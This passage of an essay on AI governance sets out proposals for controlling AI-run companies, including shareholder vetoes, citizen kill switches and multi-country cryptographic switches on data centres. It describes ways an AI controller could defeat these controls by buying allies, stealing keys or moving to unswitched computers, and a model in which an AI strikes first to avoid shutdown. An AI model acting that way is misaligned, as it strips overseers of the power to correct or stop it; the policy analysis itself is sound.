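He also intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, not for a world that AI systems run. The promise not to seize a company also gives up one way of removing a dangerous controller, though the government could still ban unsafe products or stop the development of new models.

Bostrom gives a reason to worry less about the exact size of anyone's share. If AI makes the economy astronomically large, one slightly generous owner of 1,000 galaxies could make everybody rich by giving away 0.1%. Similarly, a controller who took 99% of a profit that had grown a thousandfold would leave shareholders with ten times the original profit. Bostrom warns that such growth may not happen, and that people also care how much they have compared with others. Trammell and Ho describe a similar arrangement in which rich owners of robots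 cooperate with each other only as long as each gives money to everybody else. They say that a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end it, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

Trammell and Ho briefly mention a more modest idea, letting minority shareholders veto certain changes to company policy. The most useful vetoes would cover actions that are hard to reverse, such as issuing shares, moving to a place with weaker laws, replacing the auditor or giving the company's software to another firm. A veto over ordinary business could hurt investment, as minority votes seem to have done at Chinese companies. Vetoes don't protect shareholders if the AI system can copy the software without their approval.

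Citizens could use such powers more easily through a sovereign wealth fund, which Trammell and Ho think might solve the problem of coordinating many small owners. A fund that owned a fifth of a company could afford good auditors and would have reason to study each proposal before voting. But citizens would then depend on the state to pass the dividends on to them.

Trammell and Ho's most extreme example is universal basic capital with kill switches. Each citizen would own valuable equipment and a device to direct it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then withhold their capital, as striking workers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho accept that this may sound cartoonish and could be extremely dangerous if done badly, and they use it mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

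A kill switch could let citizens enforce payment without a court. Suppose a citizen's equipment earns 100 a year, and the company that runs it owes the citizen 80 but pays only 20. Shutting the equipment down for a year would cost the citizen 20 and the company 80. If the company then paid in full, the citizen would receive 60 more in every later year. But one citizen's equipment may not matter to a large company, so many people would have to act together, and some would need the 20 to live on.

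Bostrom's version gives the switches to countries, as a defence against an American seizure of the company. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while they received at least N messages. Stopping them would take

M − N + 1

countries. With nine countries, the choices include:

| Messages needed to keep running | Countries needed to stop the data centres |
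|---|---|
| 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 |

If any one country could stop everything, it could blackmail the rest. If six had to agree, a controller would need the support of only four to keep running. It might win them over with money, steal their keys or move its work to computers without switches. An AI controller might be better at all of this than a human one.

Off switches on data centres could also provoke the conflict they are meant to prevent. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the threat of being switched off gives an AI system reason to strike first. Using the switches only when dividends go unpaid might reduce that threat, but an auditor or a court would have to decide whether the company had failed to pay, and the AI system would have to trust the decision.
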